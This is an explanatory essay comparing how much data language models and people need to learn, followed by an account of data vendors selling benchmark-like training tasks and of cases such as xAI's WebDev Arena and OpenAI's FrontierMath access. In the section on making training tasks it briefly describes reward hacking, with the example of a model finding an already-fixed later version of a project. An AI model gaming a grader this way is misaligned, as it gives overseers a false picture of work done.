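The organisers discovered the last of these when they tried to save computing time by replacing fine-tuning with prompting. They cite earlier work suggesting that the internal circuits for learning from examples in a prompt form only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A person encounters about 200 million in a lifetime, so if the figure holds generally, today's models need more than ten times that amount before they can learn this way.

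Training models more like children has helped less than one might expect. Many teams tried a *curriculum*, moving from easy text to harder text, but the strongest entries usually changed the model's design or training task instead. Still, one 2024 team improved its model by hiding nouns and verbs first and other kinds of words later, and a curriculum-trained model was among the top entries in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which drew 18 teams. Adding pictures has worked less well, and no entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' baselines for models trained on both images and text. The entrants had to use image data that the organisers had already processed, which may have held the models back, so it would be rash to conclude that sight doesn't help children.

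BabyLM is also a small academic competition, so its failures are weak evidence about what a leading developer could do with the same words and a thousand times the budget. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) extended the competition to Dutch and Chinese but kept the word limits.

### What more computing power can do with fixed data

Developers also have reason to care about sample efficiency, because data will become scarcer than computing power. The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed set of text and unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person.

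They began with the obvious approach, a larger model and more passes over the text. This worked only up to a point. After too many passes, the loss on new text started to rise because the model was *overfitting*, that is, learning details of its training text that don't carry over. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. (In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, adding parameters always lowers the loss.)

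The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. With about 30 times the usual amount, larger models once again did better than smaller ones. The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one model with the same total number of parameters.

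The obvious approach would need 3.75 times as much data to match the loss of a group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raises that to 5.17 times. The loss in that limit is 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the obvious approach, so the typical probability given to the correct next token rises from 2.4% to 4.2%. Benchmark results also improved. A single model of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by a group of eight, kept 83% of the group's advantage.

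The researchers found a larger gain in mathematics, where they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But that figure doesn't count the data used in Llama's pretraining, so it provides little evidence about sample efficiency when a model is trained from scratch.

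Qin and colleagues trained models of up to 600 million parameters, either repeating the training text or having another model paraphrase it, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. The gains from both methods reached a limit. With 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition worked better above about 190 million.

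Their fitted equation predicts that repetition can help small datasets proportionally far more than large ones. Unlimited passes over 200 million tokens would be about as useful as 4.6 billion fresh tokens, 23 times the original amount. For 30 trillion tokens and a trillion parameters, the predicted gain is only about 16%, though this extrapolates far beyond the models they trained, and the equation's constants are uncertain.

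The 23-fold and 5.17-fold figures shouldn't be multiplied together, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repetition. At the 23-fold figure alone, a model with a person's supply of text could learn as much as it would from 4.6 billion fresh tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would still have had over 6,000 times that amount.

### Does replay dissolve the gap?

Some people think the gap is mostly an artifact of counting each experience once. Brains replay recent experiences, and people rehearse conversations and imagine how things might have gone. A child's 200 million tokens may amount to many more once we count these repetitions. Language models may look inefficient only because developers have had so much fresh text that they seldom needed to reuse any.

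Game-playing programs offer some support. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a model of how a game works and uses it to look ahead before choosing a move. It also repeatedly reanalyses stored play as its model improves. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. It beat the human score on 15 of the games, but did badly on several that require long exploration with few rewards. Systems like this show that a program can learn a lot from little experience if it does enough computation on that experience.

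Steven Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when data is scarce but thinks they are irrelevant when comparing people with AI. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. People learn chess with far fewer games, real or imagined. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", Byrnes says he would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million games as a very important part of how it learned.

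He adds that people replaying a memory aren't paying attention to what is in front of them, so replay takes the place of new experience. This argument is less persuasive for replay during sleep, but there isn't enough sleep to make up the difference. A brain that spent ten hours every night replaying the day's language at 20 times normal speed would get through it about 14 times, not 150,000.

So replay may well explain part of why people learn quickly, but repetition alone can't explain most of the gap. Repetition lets developers pay for more computation instead of finding more text. Whether it makes a model more like a person depends on the comparison. If we're measuring how much practice a learner needs, every pass counts, so a model that goes over a small library thousands of times hasn't become an efficient learner. For judging a test score, though, only the variety of the text matters,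 and repetition doesn't increase it. A model trained on 200 million tokens, however many times over, would be about as likely as a person to have seen a question much like one on the exam.

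## How quickly do trained models learn something new?

Sample efficiency on a new task excludes the trillions of tokens a model was already trained on, and an adult's decades of experience. A model's sample efficiency depends heavily on whether it learns the task from its prompt or through further training.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

A model doing *in-context learning*, or prompt learning, draws on instructions, examples or a record of earlier attempts in its prompt. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates a new English phrase into French after its prompt shows several phrases with their translations. The weights don't change, so the model keeps what it has learned only as long as the material stays in its prompt. Further training, by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, changes the weights, so the effect lasts.

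A model can perform very differently depending on whether it gets the same data in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as one that names Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly every answer right with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on it.

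Fine-tuning on the sentence about Barrington makes the description more likely to follow the name, but it doesn't directly make the name more likely to follow the description. The fine-tuned model kept outputting names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the question. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can apply reasoning skills from pretraining to it, such as reversing a sentence.

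The difference isn't always so large. Lampinen and colleagues also tested models on connected facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, and prompt learning was only moderately better. Questions about a category that had appeared in only one fact were hard with both methods.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of practice. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained part of the reason in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of actions before it gets a single grade, which is its only feedback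 on all of them. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, far less than a page of explanation in a prompt.

### Characters, Atari games and driving

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 others. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and a standard deep network 13.5% of the time. A program the researchers designed to treat each character as a series of pen strokes was wrong 3.3% of the time. It had already learned how people write from 30 other alphabets, so, like the people, it had a lot of relevant preparation before it saw the single example.

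In 2021, EfficientZero, the predecessor of EfficientZero V2, reached 109% of a human player's score on the median Atari game after two hours of play on each game. DQN, an earlier program, had used about 500 times as much play to get similar results. But researchers had been working on the Atari benchmark for years. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested EfficientZero V2 on a set of puzzle games and found that it needed orders of magnitude more moves than people to win a level for the first time.

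For other programs trained by reinforcement learning, the amount of practice needed varies widely from game to game. In *PlayTrain* (2026), people played eight simple games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. One standard training method matched their average score on a Flappy Bird game after a million steps. Another needed 81 million steps to do so on CoinRun, a running-and-jumping game. On two of the eight games, neither method matched the human average.

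These programs start each game with random weights, whereas people already know that walls are solid and that falling is usually bad. Botos and colleagues also tested EMPA, a program with built-in knowledge of the kinds of rules their games could have. It took about as many moves as people to get its first wins, which suggests that much of the human advantage on such games comes from knowing what to look for.

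Driving raises the same problem. Patel says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for self-driving cars as a teenager gets from 20 hours of practice and sixteen years of general experience. Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day is about 82,000 hours, so the companies would have needed at least 80 million to 800 million hours. Patel gives no source for the comparison. The companies are also aiming for much better driving than a teenager manages after 20 hours.

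Sutskever, who puts the practice at 10 hours, thinks evolution may explain much of why people learn to drive so quickly. He says that as a five-year-old who loved cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though he had spent most of his life at home and hadn't seen much variety. He considers language, mathematics and programming more informative because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he told Patel, they "might have just better machine learning, period."

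### Programming languages with little training text

An unfamiliar programming language is therefore a useful test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can solve 80 short problems in five languages that people invented mostly for fun. The problems start with adding two numbers, and some are harder than counting the primes up to a limit. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything, and a program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

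The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five rare languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model scored above 6.2% in any language on its first attempt. The paper says that adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores it lists show an average gain of about a quarter of a point. The highest score under any method was 11.2%, from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in any direction across a grid. The model could revise each program up to five times after seeing what went wrong. In the rare languages, no model solved any problem beyond the easiest quarter.

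In a workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra concluded that models don't genuinely learn from prompts, which mostly activate existing knowledge. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because the languages are hard as well as rare and the study has no human comparison. Most professional programmers would probably also fail to write a prime counter in Brainfuck after reading the manual, with at most five chances to fix it.

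Much better results appeared within months. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to models working as agents, which could run their programs any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next and submit three answers to each. This study excluded the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was too slow. Two of the models had also been tested in the first study, and the table shows the percentage of problems each solved.

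| Language | GPT-5.4, first attempt | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, first attempt | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Another strong agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 86.9%. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed. When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64.

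It is debatable whether this counts as learning Brainfuck. Writing a working generator requires knowing exactly what each command does, and human programmers also prefer to let software write low-level code. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems when it could test its work, compared with two on its first attempt in the earlier study. But the best results came from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and a model with less practice in Python might not have managed that.

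Weaker models couldn't use Opus's method even after being told how. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice based on that method. With a small library of ready-made Python parts, it solved 64. The difference between models matters to anyone choosing one for unfamiliar work, but ordinary benchmarks barely show it. The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in popular Python projects, while their averages on the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%.

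Sharma and colleagues used rare languages, but they don't claim that the models had never seen them. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford found a way to rule out earlier exposure when they built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, decades before Python existed. They then gave it Python problems, with a few working functions in the prompt as examples.

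*Introducing talkie* includes a problem in which the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. The model copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus. The program is tiny, and the test allowed 100 tries at each problem, but the model could not have remembered the answer. It seems to have worked out from the prompt that undoing a shift means subtracting, and where in the code to subtract.

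### People and models playing the same new games

In several studies from 2026, people and language models played the same games. Botos and colleagues used simple puzzle games on a grid, in which players have to find out what each coloured object does. Thirty-two adults played in a brain scanner, with a minute for each level. Eight open models, all from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, received the objects' positions and colours as text, along with some general hints about such games.

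Most of the models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, but people solved 75% of the levels and the models between 11% and 65%. The move counts include only levels that a player won, so a model can look quick while failing the hard levels. People also improved more after their first win. They needed a median of 32 moves to win the same level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had identified a shorter one in their written reasoning.

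*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Players had five rounds of each game, or ten for the hardest. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The scores below are from each player's best round, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible result.

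| Player | Best round | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, the software that sets a model's tools and memory. The top-student row takes the best of more than 20 people in each game, while a model's figure is an average over three runs. The average student is therefore a fairer comparison than the top students, who beat every model, a result the paper emphasises. Ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode did better than the average student. The students could not write code while playing, though the models could, and some students may have lost interest. In a game about predicting a machine's behaviour, the two best human players had almost stopped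 experimenting by the fourth round.

The study also shows that the models were learning during the games. When the researchers erased the record of earlier rounds, Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points between the first rounds and the last. With the full record in its prompt, it rose by 11.4 points. Kimi K3's score changed by 0.3 points without the record and 16.9 with it. The weights did not change, so the improvement must have come from what the models had seen in the games.

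In half of the games, the characters or layout could change each round while the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points a round when it replayed an identical game, but by only 2.2 when these details changed. Opus 5's rate fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Some of the weaker models had learned what worked but not why, and kept choosing the same position on a menu after the dishes had changed.

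People may still be better at revising a strategy. Li and colleagues compared the top three students in each game with Opus 5. After a round worse than the one before, the students set a personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the model. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, found a similar contrast in three strategy games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello tend to flip as many discs as they can, which often leaves them with poor moves later. Over repeated games, people shifted fairly steadily towards moves that pay off in the long run, while the agents' gains were erratic and often didn't last.

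### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a fundamental problem. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who does very well after only 100 hours. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. As an everyday example, he described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

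Patel's version is about how much training each additional skill takes. He argues that evolution might explain the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but not the training needed afterwards. A model that already has a broad education still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for one more office task, and then many attempts at each example, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

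There is a good reply to this. The experts and repeated attempts are the price of changing a model's weights, and a fairer match for an educated adult with a new manual is a model with the same manual in its prompt. On that comparison, Patel's example now counts against him. GPT-5.4 wrote working programs in four rare languages with documentation, an interpreter and no professors, and Opus 5 got more out of a few rounds of a strange game than the average student did. (Sutskever was speaking before either model existed.)

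However, prompt learning resembles an adult's learning only in the first days with something new. After a year in a job, an employee has absorbed thousands of small lessons, while a model starts each session with only the notes that fit in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues cut their largest datasets to an eighth of the size for prompt learning, partly because longer prompts confused the models. Developers could train a model further on its notes to make the knowledge last, but that training takes a lot of data.

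Lampinen and colleagues found a possible way round this. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write down what followed from it, including the reversed facts. Fine-tuning on these notes as well as the original data closed most of the gap, and sometimes did better than learning from the prompt. So far they have shown this mainly for small collections of invented facts, and it is unclear how well it would work for something like a year's experience of accountancy.

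The two sides also mean different things by generalising. The games measure how fast a player improves at one game, while Sutskever's claim is about whether practice at one thing makes a learner better at others, as it did for the second student. A model could improve quickly at a single game and still carry little of what it learned over to other tasks.

Researchers could test his claim by giving people and models the same practice in one unfamiliar skill, then measuring how much faster each learns a related one. Running the test for weeks, instead of five or ten rounds, would also show whether models keep accumulating knowledge or level off once their prompts are full. If the practice helped models as much as it helped people, it would be hard to argue that models generalise dramatically worse.

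In a second experiment, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without material related to the new task, as talkie's developers did by pairing models trained on pre-1931 text with models trained on the web. They could then count how many examples each model needs to learn the task. If the model trained without the related material needed only a few more, prompt learning would look like a general ability. If it needed thousands more, how quickly today's models learn would mostly reflect how much they had already trained on similar tasks. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading closed models because they don't know what those models were trained on.

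## Do AI developers train on benchmark-like data made by hired people?

Some AI developers do. Developers pay outside companies for custom tasks written by experts, and several of these companies sell training sets named after well-known benchmarks. Outsiders can't see how much of this material went into any given leading model.

These companies, called data vendors, sell worked examples, grading rubrics and RL environments. The largest now take in more than a billion dollars a year.

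### How people make a training task

For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and startups that build RL environments. The interviewees are unnamed and many sell environments, but their accounts of making tasks are consistent with what vendors publish.

In *Freelance Haskell devs wanted*, a notice on a programmers' forum, the vendor Parsewave asks for realistic coding tasks in the language Haskell that current models get wrong and that a senior developer wouldn't find easy. The programmer thinks up the problem, writes a solution and writes tests that catch bad answers.

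In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Ege Erdil, the vendor's chief technology officer, suggests finding such tasks by trying to use the model for real work, noticing where it fails, and then working out how a program could check the result. The task has to be near the limit of what the model can do. A test of whether a language model can pick up a microphone would be easy to write but useless, because every model would score zero.

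Office work takes more preparation. For its APEX-Agents tasks, the vendor Mercor has experts build a "world", a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slideshows, plus email and chat. Many tasks can share one world. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a world in which the model, acting as a corporate lawyer, must check whether a company's payouts to shareholders comply with US tax law. An open model found the right records but assumed that the payouts matched each person's stake, and wrote a professional-looking memo approving them. After training on other Mercor tasks, the model did the calculations and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder in two separate years.

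A program can't mark a legal memo against a single right answer, so an expert writes a rubric and a second language model checks which criteria the memo meets. Code is easier to mark because the grader can run tests that failed before the model's changes and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

The tasks then go through quality checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. On a coding task, for example, the model might find a later version of the project in which someone has already fixed the bug. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. A second expert may also attempt the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it can be done.

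Graders can also be unfair to the model. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that models struggled to learn one group of tasks, which Mercor graded by comparing the files before and after the model's work. The software that extracted the files' contents was at fault, and the models could learn the tasks after Mercor replaced it.

Finally, the model trains on its own attempts at tasks. In GRPO, a common training method, it makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If one attempt in 64 scores 1 for succeeding and the rest score 0, the average is 1/64, so the successful attempt is far above average and the others are slightly below. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

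Developers therefore want tasks that the model fails most of the time but not always. Several interviewees mentioned a minimum success rate of 2 or 3%. At 2%, the chance that at least one attempt in 64 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{64} \approx 0.73$$

and with 128 attempts it rises to 0.92. A task becomes less useful as the model gets better at it, and one interviewee suggested dropping it at a success rate of around 70%. Erdil adds that developers usually go back to a task only a couple of times in a training run, because models generalise poorly from too little variety. They need a constant supply of new tasks, each calibrated to what the current model can almost do.

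### What the data costs and who sells it

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody (2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. He says that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train AI models. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company's revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year in June.

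The figure of five million experts needs some caution, because most of them must have done little or no paid work in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a Mercor financial document obtained by the technology site The Information. Mercor took in $614 million in those six months, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, and paid about two-thirds of the total to its contractors. Shared among five million people, that comes to about $80 each.

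Other vendors have also grown quickly. The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now earns from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimated that Surge AI was close to $1 billion as well, and counted more than 35 companies building RL environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Scale AI was one of the largest vendors, with more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024. After Meta invested $14.3 billion in it, several of Meta's rivals mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were asking for.

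Pay for writing the tasks varies widely. Surge AI's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* offers $100 to $150 an hour or more for building coding environments and benchmarks. Parsewave pays $80 or $90 for a task that takes about two hours. Mindrift's *Software Engineering Evaluation Specialist* offers up to $35 an hour for a role labelled "Terminal Bench", the name of a benchmark in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

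According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, developers usually pay vendors $200 to $2,000 a task, though an unusually complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. A working copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of an office program such as Slack can cost up to $300,000. Exclusive access to the data costs four or five times as much.

Total spending on this data is still small next to spending on computing. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, according to a 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite, while OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, more than the price of most tasks. Buying cheap, badly made tasks would therefore waste more money on computing than it saved.

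### How developers decide what to buy

Developers began with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Demand for mathematics may now be falling, partly because mathematical skill carries over poorly to other tasks. The main growth is in office work such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that developers care most about work that is valuable and measurable, and that office work is both.

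Coding tasks have changed too. Early ones closely resembled the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, while newer ones give the model an issue tracker, a code editor and other tools a working programmer would have. Developers probably wouldn't pay for these newer tasks if they only wanted to raise their SWE-bench scores.

Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen companies that sell environments, often as their first customer, and sometimes advises them on how to build environments. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is hiring its own staff to take over some of the work. At Google, researchers on different teams make their own purchases.

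None of the people Barber and Denain quote says that a developer ordered tasks to raise its score on a particular benchmark. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since vendors often don't know how developers use the tasks. But it does suggest that developers care about more than benchmark scores, and the interviews plausibly describe them buying data for jobs that their customers want done.

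Benchmarks can also steer a model's development even when its training data contains nothing like them. Erdil says that for every model a developer releases, it has hundreds of intermediate versions that outsiders never see. Researchers run these versions on sets of test tasks, often dozens of times per task, to decide which changes to keep. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count this practice as a form of "training on the test task". When a version scores badly on some group of tasks, an obvious response is to buy more tasks of that kind, though how often developers do this is a matter of inference.

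### Training sets named after benchmarks

The best documentary evidence of targeting is in the vendors' own catalogues. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* lists more than 50,000 ready-made tasks that AI developers can license for training. Four of its featured datasets share a name with a benchmark:

| Dataset | Training tasks on sale | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| SWEBench Ext. | 12,000 | Fix real problems in software projects |
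| TerminalBench | 10,000 | Carry out jobs from a command line |
| BrowseComp | 3,558 | Find hard-to-locate facts on the web |
| APEX Agents | 2,620 | Do office work in law, finance and other fields |

Together these make up about 28,000 tasks. Mercor also offers sets named after GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. Mercor says the world's top AI labs use the same datasets, but this is a sales claim, and Mercor doesn't name any of the labs.

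Other companies sell data similar to Mercor's. Snorkel AI advertises thousands of tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench 2.0, meant to "challenge and improve frontier models". It also sells *SWE-Bench-CLI+* for both training and testing. Turing's *Get Curated Research Datasets* includes data for coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "published gains on public benchmarks". Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen* reports that an open model's scores rose on three outside benchmarks after training on 1,540 of the company's tasks, and that the gains came where Toloka's environments matched the work in the test.

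Mercor's training guide gives stronger evidence of similarity than a shared name, which could just mean a shared subject. The company trained two open models on 1,928 tasks that it describes as having the "same shape as the public benchmark" and containing none of the benchmark's worlds or prompts. Mercor concludes that there is no contamination, which is correct in the sense that no benchmark items leaked, but the tasks are still lookalike data. The larger model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 16% to 27%. What that rise means for the model's abilities depends on how far the improvement carries over to other work.

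The catalogues list what vendors have made and expect to sell, but not who bought it, and they probably represent a small part of the business. At $2,000 a task, the top of the usual range, all 50,000 of Mercor's ready-made tasks would cost $100 million. Six customers would each have had to buy the whole catalogue at that price to account for the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of that revenue presumably came from custom projects, which vendors don't advertise.

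Some developers document their own benchmark-oriented training. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers built a large set of terminal tasks, trained three Nemotron-Terminal models on it, and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers released the models and most of the data, so others can check how closely the data resembles the test. But these are small open models and the published data is synthetic, so the paper doesn't show what developers of leading closed models buy from human experts.

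### xAI and WebDev Arena

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used contractors working through Scale AI to raise its Grok model's position on WebDev Arena, a public leaderboard.

In WebDev Arena, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a user asked for a website, two anonymous models each built one, and the user voted for the better result. There was no fixed set of questions to leak, but a developer can still prepare a model for this kind of test by paying people to write similar requests and judge the answers. Such training could make Grok better at building websites that people like. Grok would then deserve a higher ranking, but that ranking would be a poorer guide to how it handles programming in general.

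The evidence for this case comes from one outlet's reporting. It is good evidence that this kind of targeting happens, but it does not show whether other developers were doing the same.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The FrontierMath case is better documented, but it concerns a developer's access to the benchmark itself. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Many people had assumed that no developer could see the problems. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems.

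Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. Epoch said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch admitted it should have done so more systematically.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it used the problems to train o3 by the time the article was published. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

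So OpenAI had access to most of a test it reported results on, but nobody has shown that it trained on the problems. Access can be valuable even without training, because a developer with its own copy of a test can score each new version of a model on it and keep the changes that help. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule this out. A held-out set would expose a model that had memorised solutions, but a model developed with the other 250 problems as a guide might do well on the 50 held-out problems too.

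### What insiders say

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described benchmark-oriented training as normal in his review of 2025. He wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks because nearly all of them are tasks with an automatic check, which makes them easy to turn into reinforcement learning environments. He thought teams would inevitably build training tasks close to the benchmarks, and that models would improve on just those kinds of task.

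Sutskever similarly told Patel in an interview that researchers want a new model to do well on tests when it comes out, so they take inspiration from the tests when deciding what kind of reinforcement learning would help. He thought this might explain why models seem so much stronger on tests than in use.

Karpathy and Sutskever both know how AI developers work, and neither had much to gain from saying this. But they didn't give figures or name a model. At the time, Karpathy was running an education company and Sutskever's company hadn't released a model, so they were describing what happens at other companies. Their statements make it more likely that the practice is widespread, but don't show what share of the training data it affects.

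### Selling both the test and the practice

Mercor ranks models on its own benchmark, APEX-Agents. In *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor says it keeps the full set of tasks private so that models can't be trained on it. It has put 480 of the tasks online. On the same page, Mercor offers more than 50,000 training tasks written by the same network of experts.

In February 2026, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues announced in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that a model trained on almost 2,000 Mercor tasks had reached first place in the APEX-Agents ranking for corporate law. Mercor had written the test, supplied the training data and published the ranking. The announcement promotes Mercor's data, and the company is open about its role. But someone who saw only the ranking could not tell that the leading model had trained on tasks from the company that wrote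 the test.

Other vendors also publish model evaluations. Surge AI sells training data on the same website where it published *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark with 50 simulated client cases. Scale AI launched a public ranking of AI models based on votes from people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

This gives vendors a reason to publish tests that current models fail, since a developer whose model scores low is a likely customer. Foody calls the wider pattern a "playbook" for companies that want their own models, in which they build public evals (tests) and then train a model. Mercor's other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, says that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on a particular business's systems and policies. He's probably right, but Mercor sells custom benchmarks to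 businesses, so he has an interest in saying so.

There are also innocent reasons for combining the two businesses. A test item and a training task both consist of a prompt, an environment and a grader, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best people to write training tasks were those who had written successful benchmarks. The file format can also be the same. Harbor, a program from the team behind Terminal-Bench, runs models on tests and also generates attempts for reinforcement learning. A vendor whose tasks work with Harbor or SWE-bench may simply be using the format its customers already have.

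### Resemblance without any wish to inflate scores

The best defence of the developers is that benchmarks are supposed to resemble valuable work. Data that teaches a model accountancy will therefore resemble any good accountancy benchmark.

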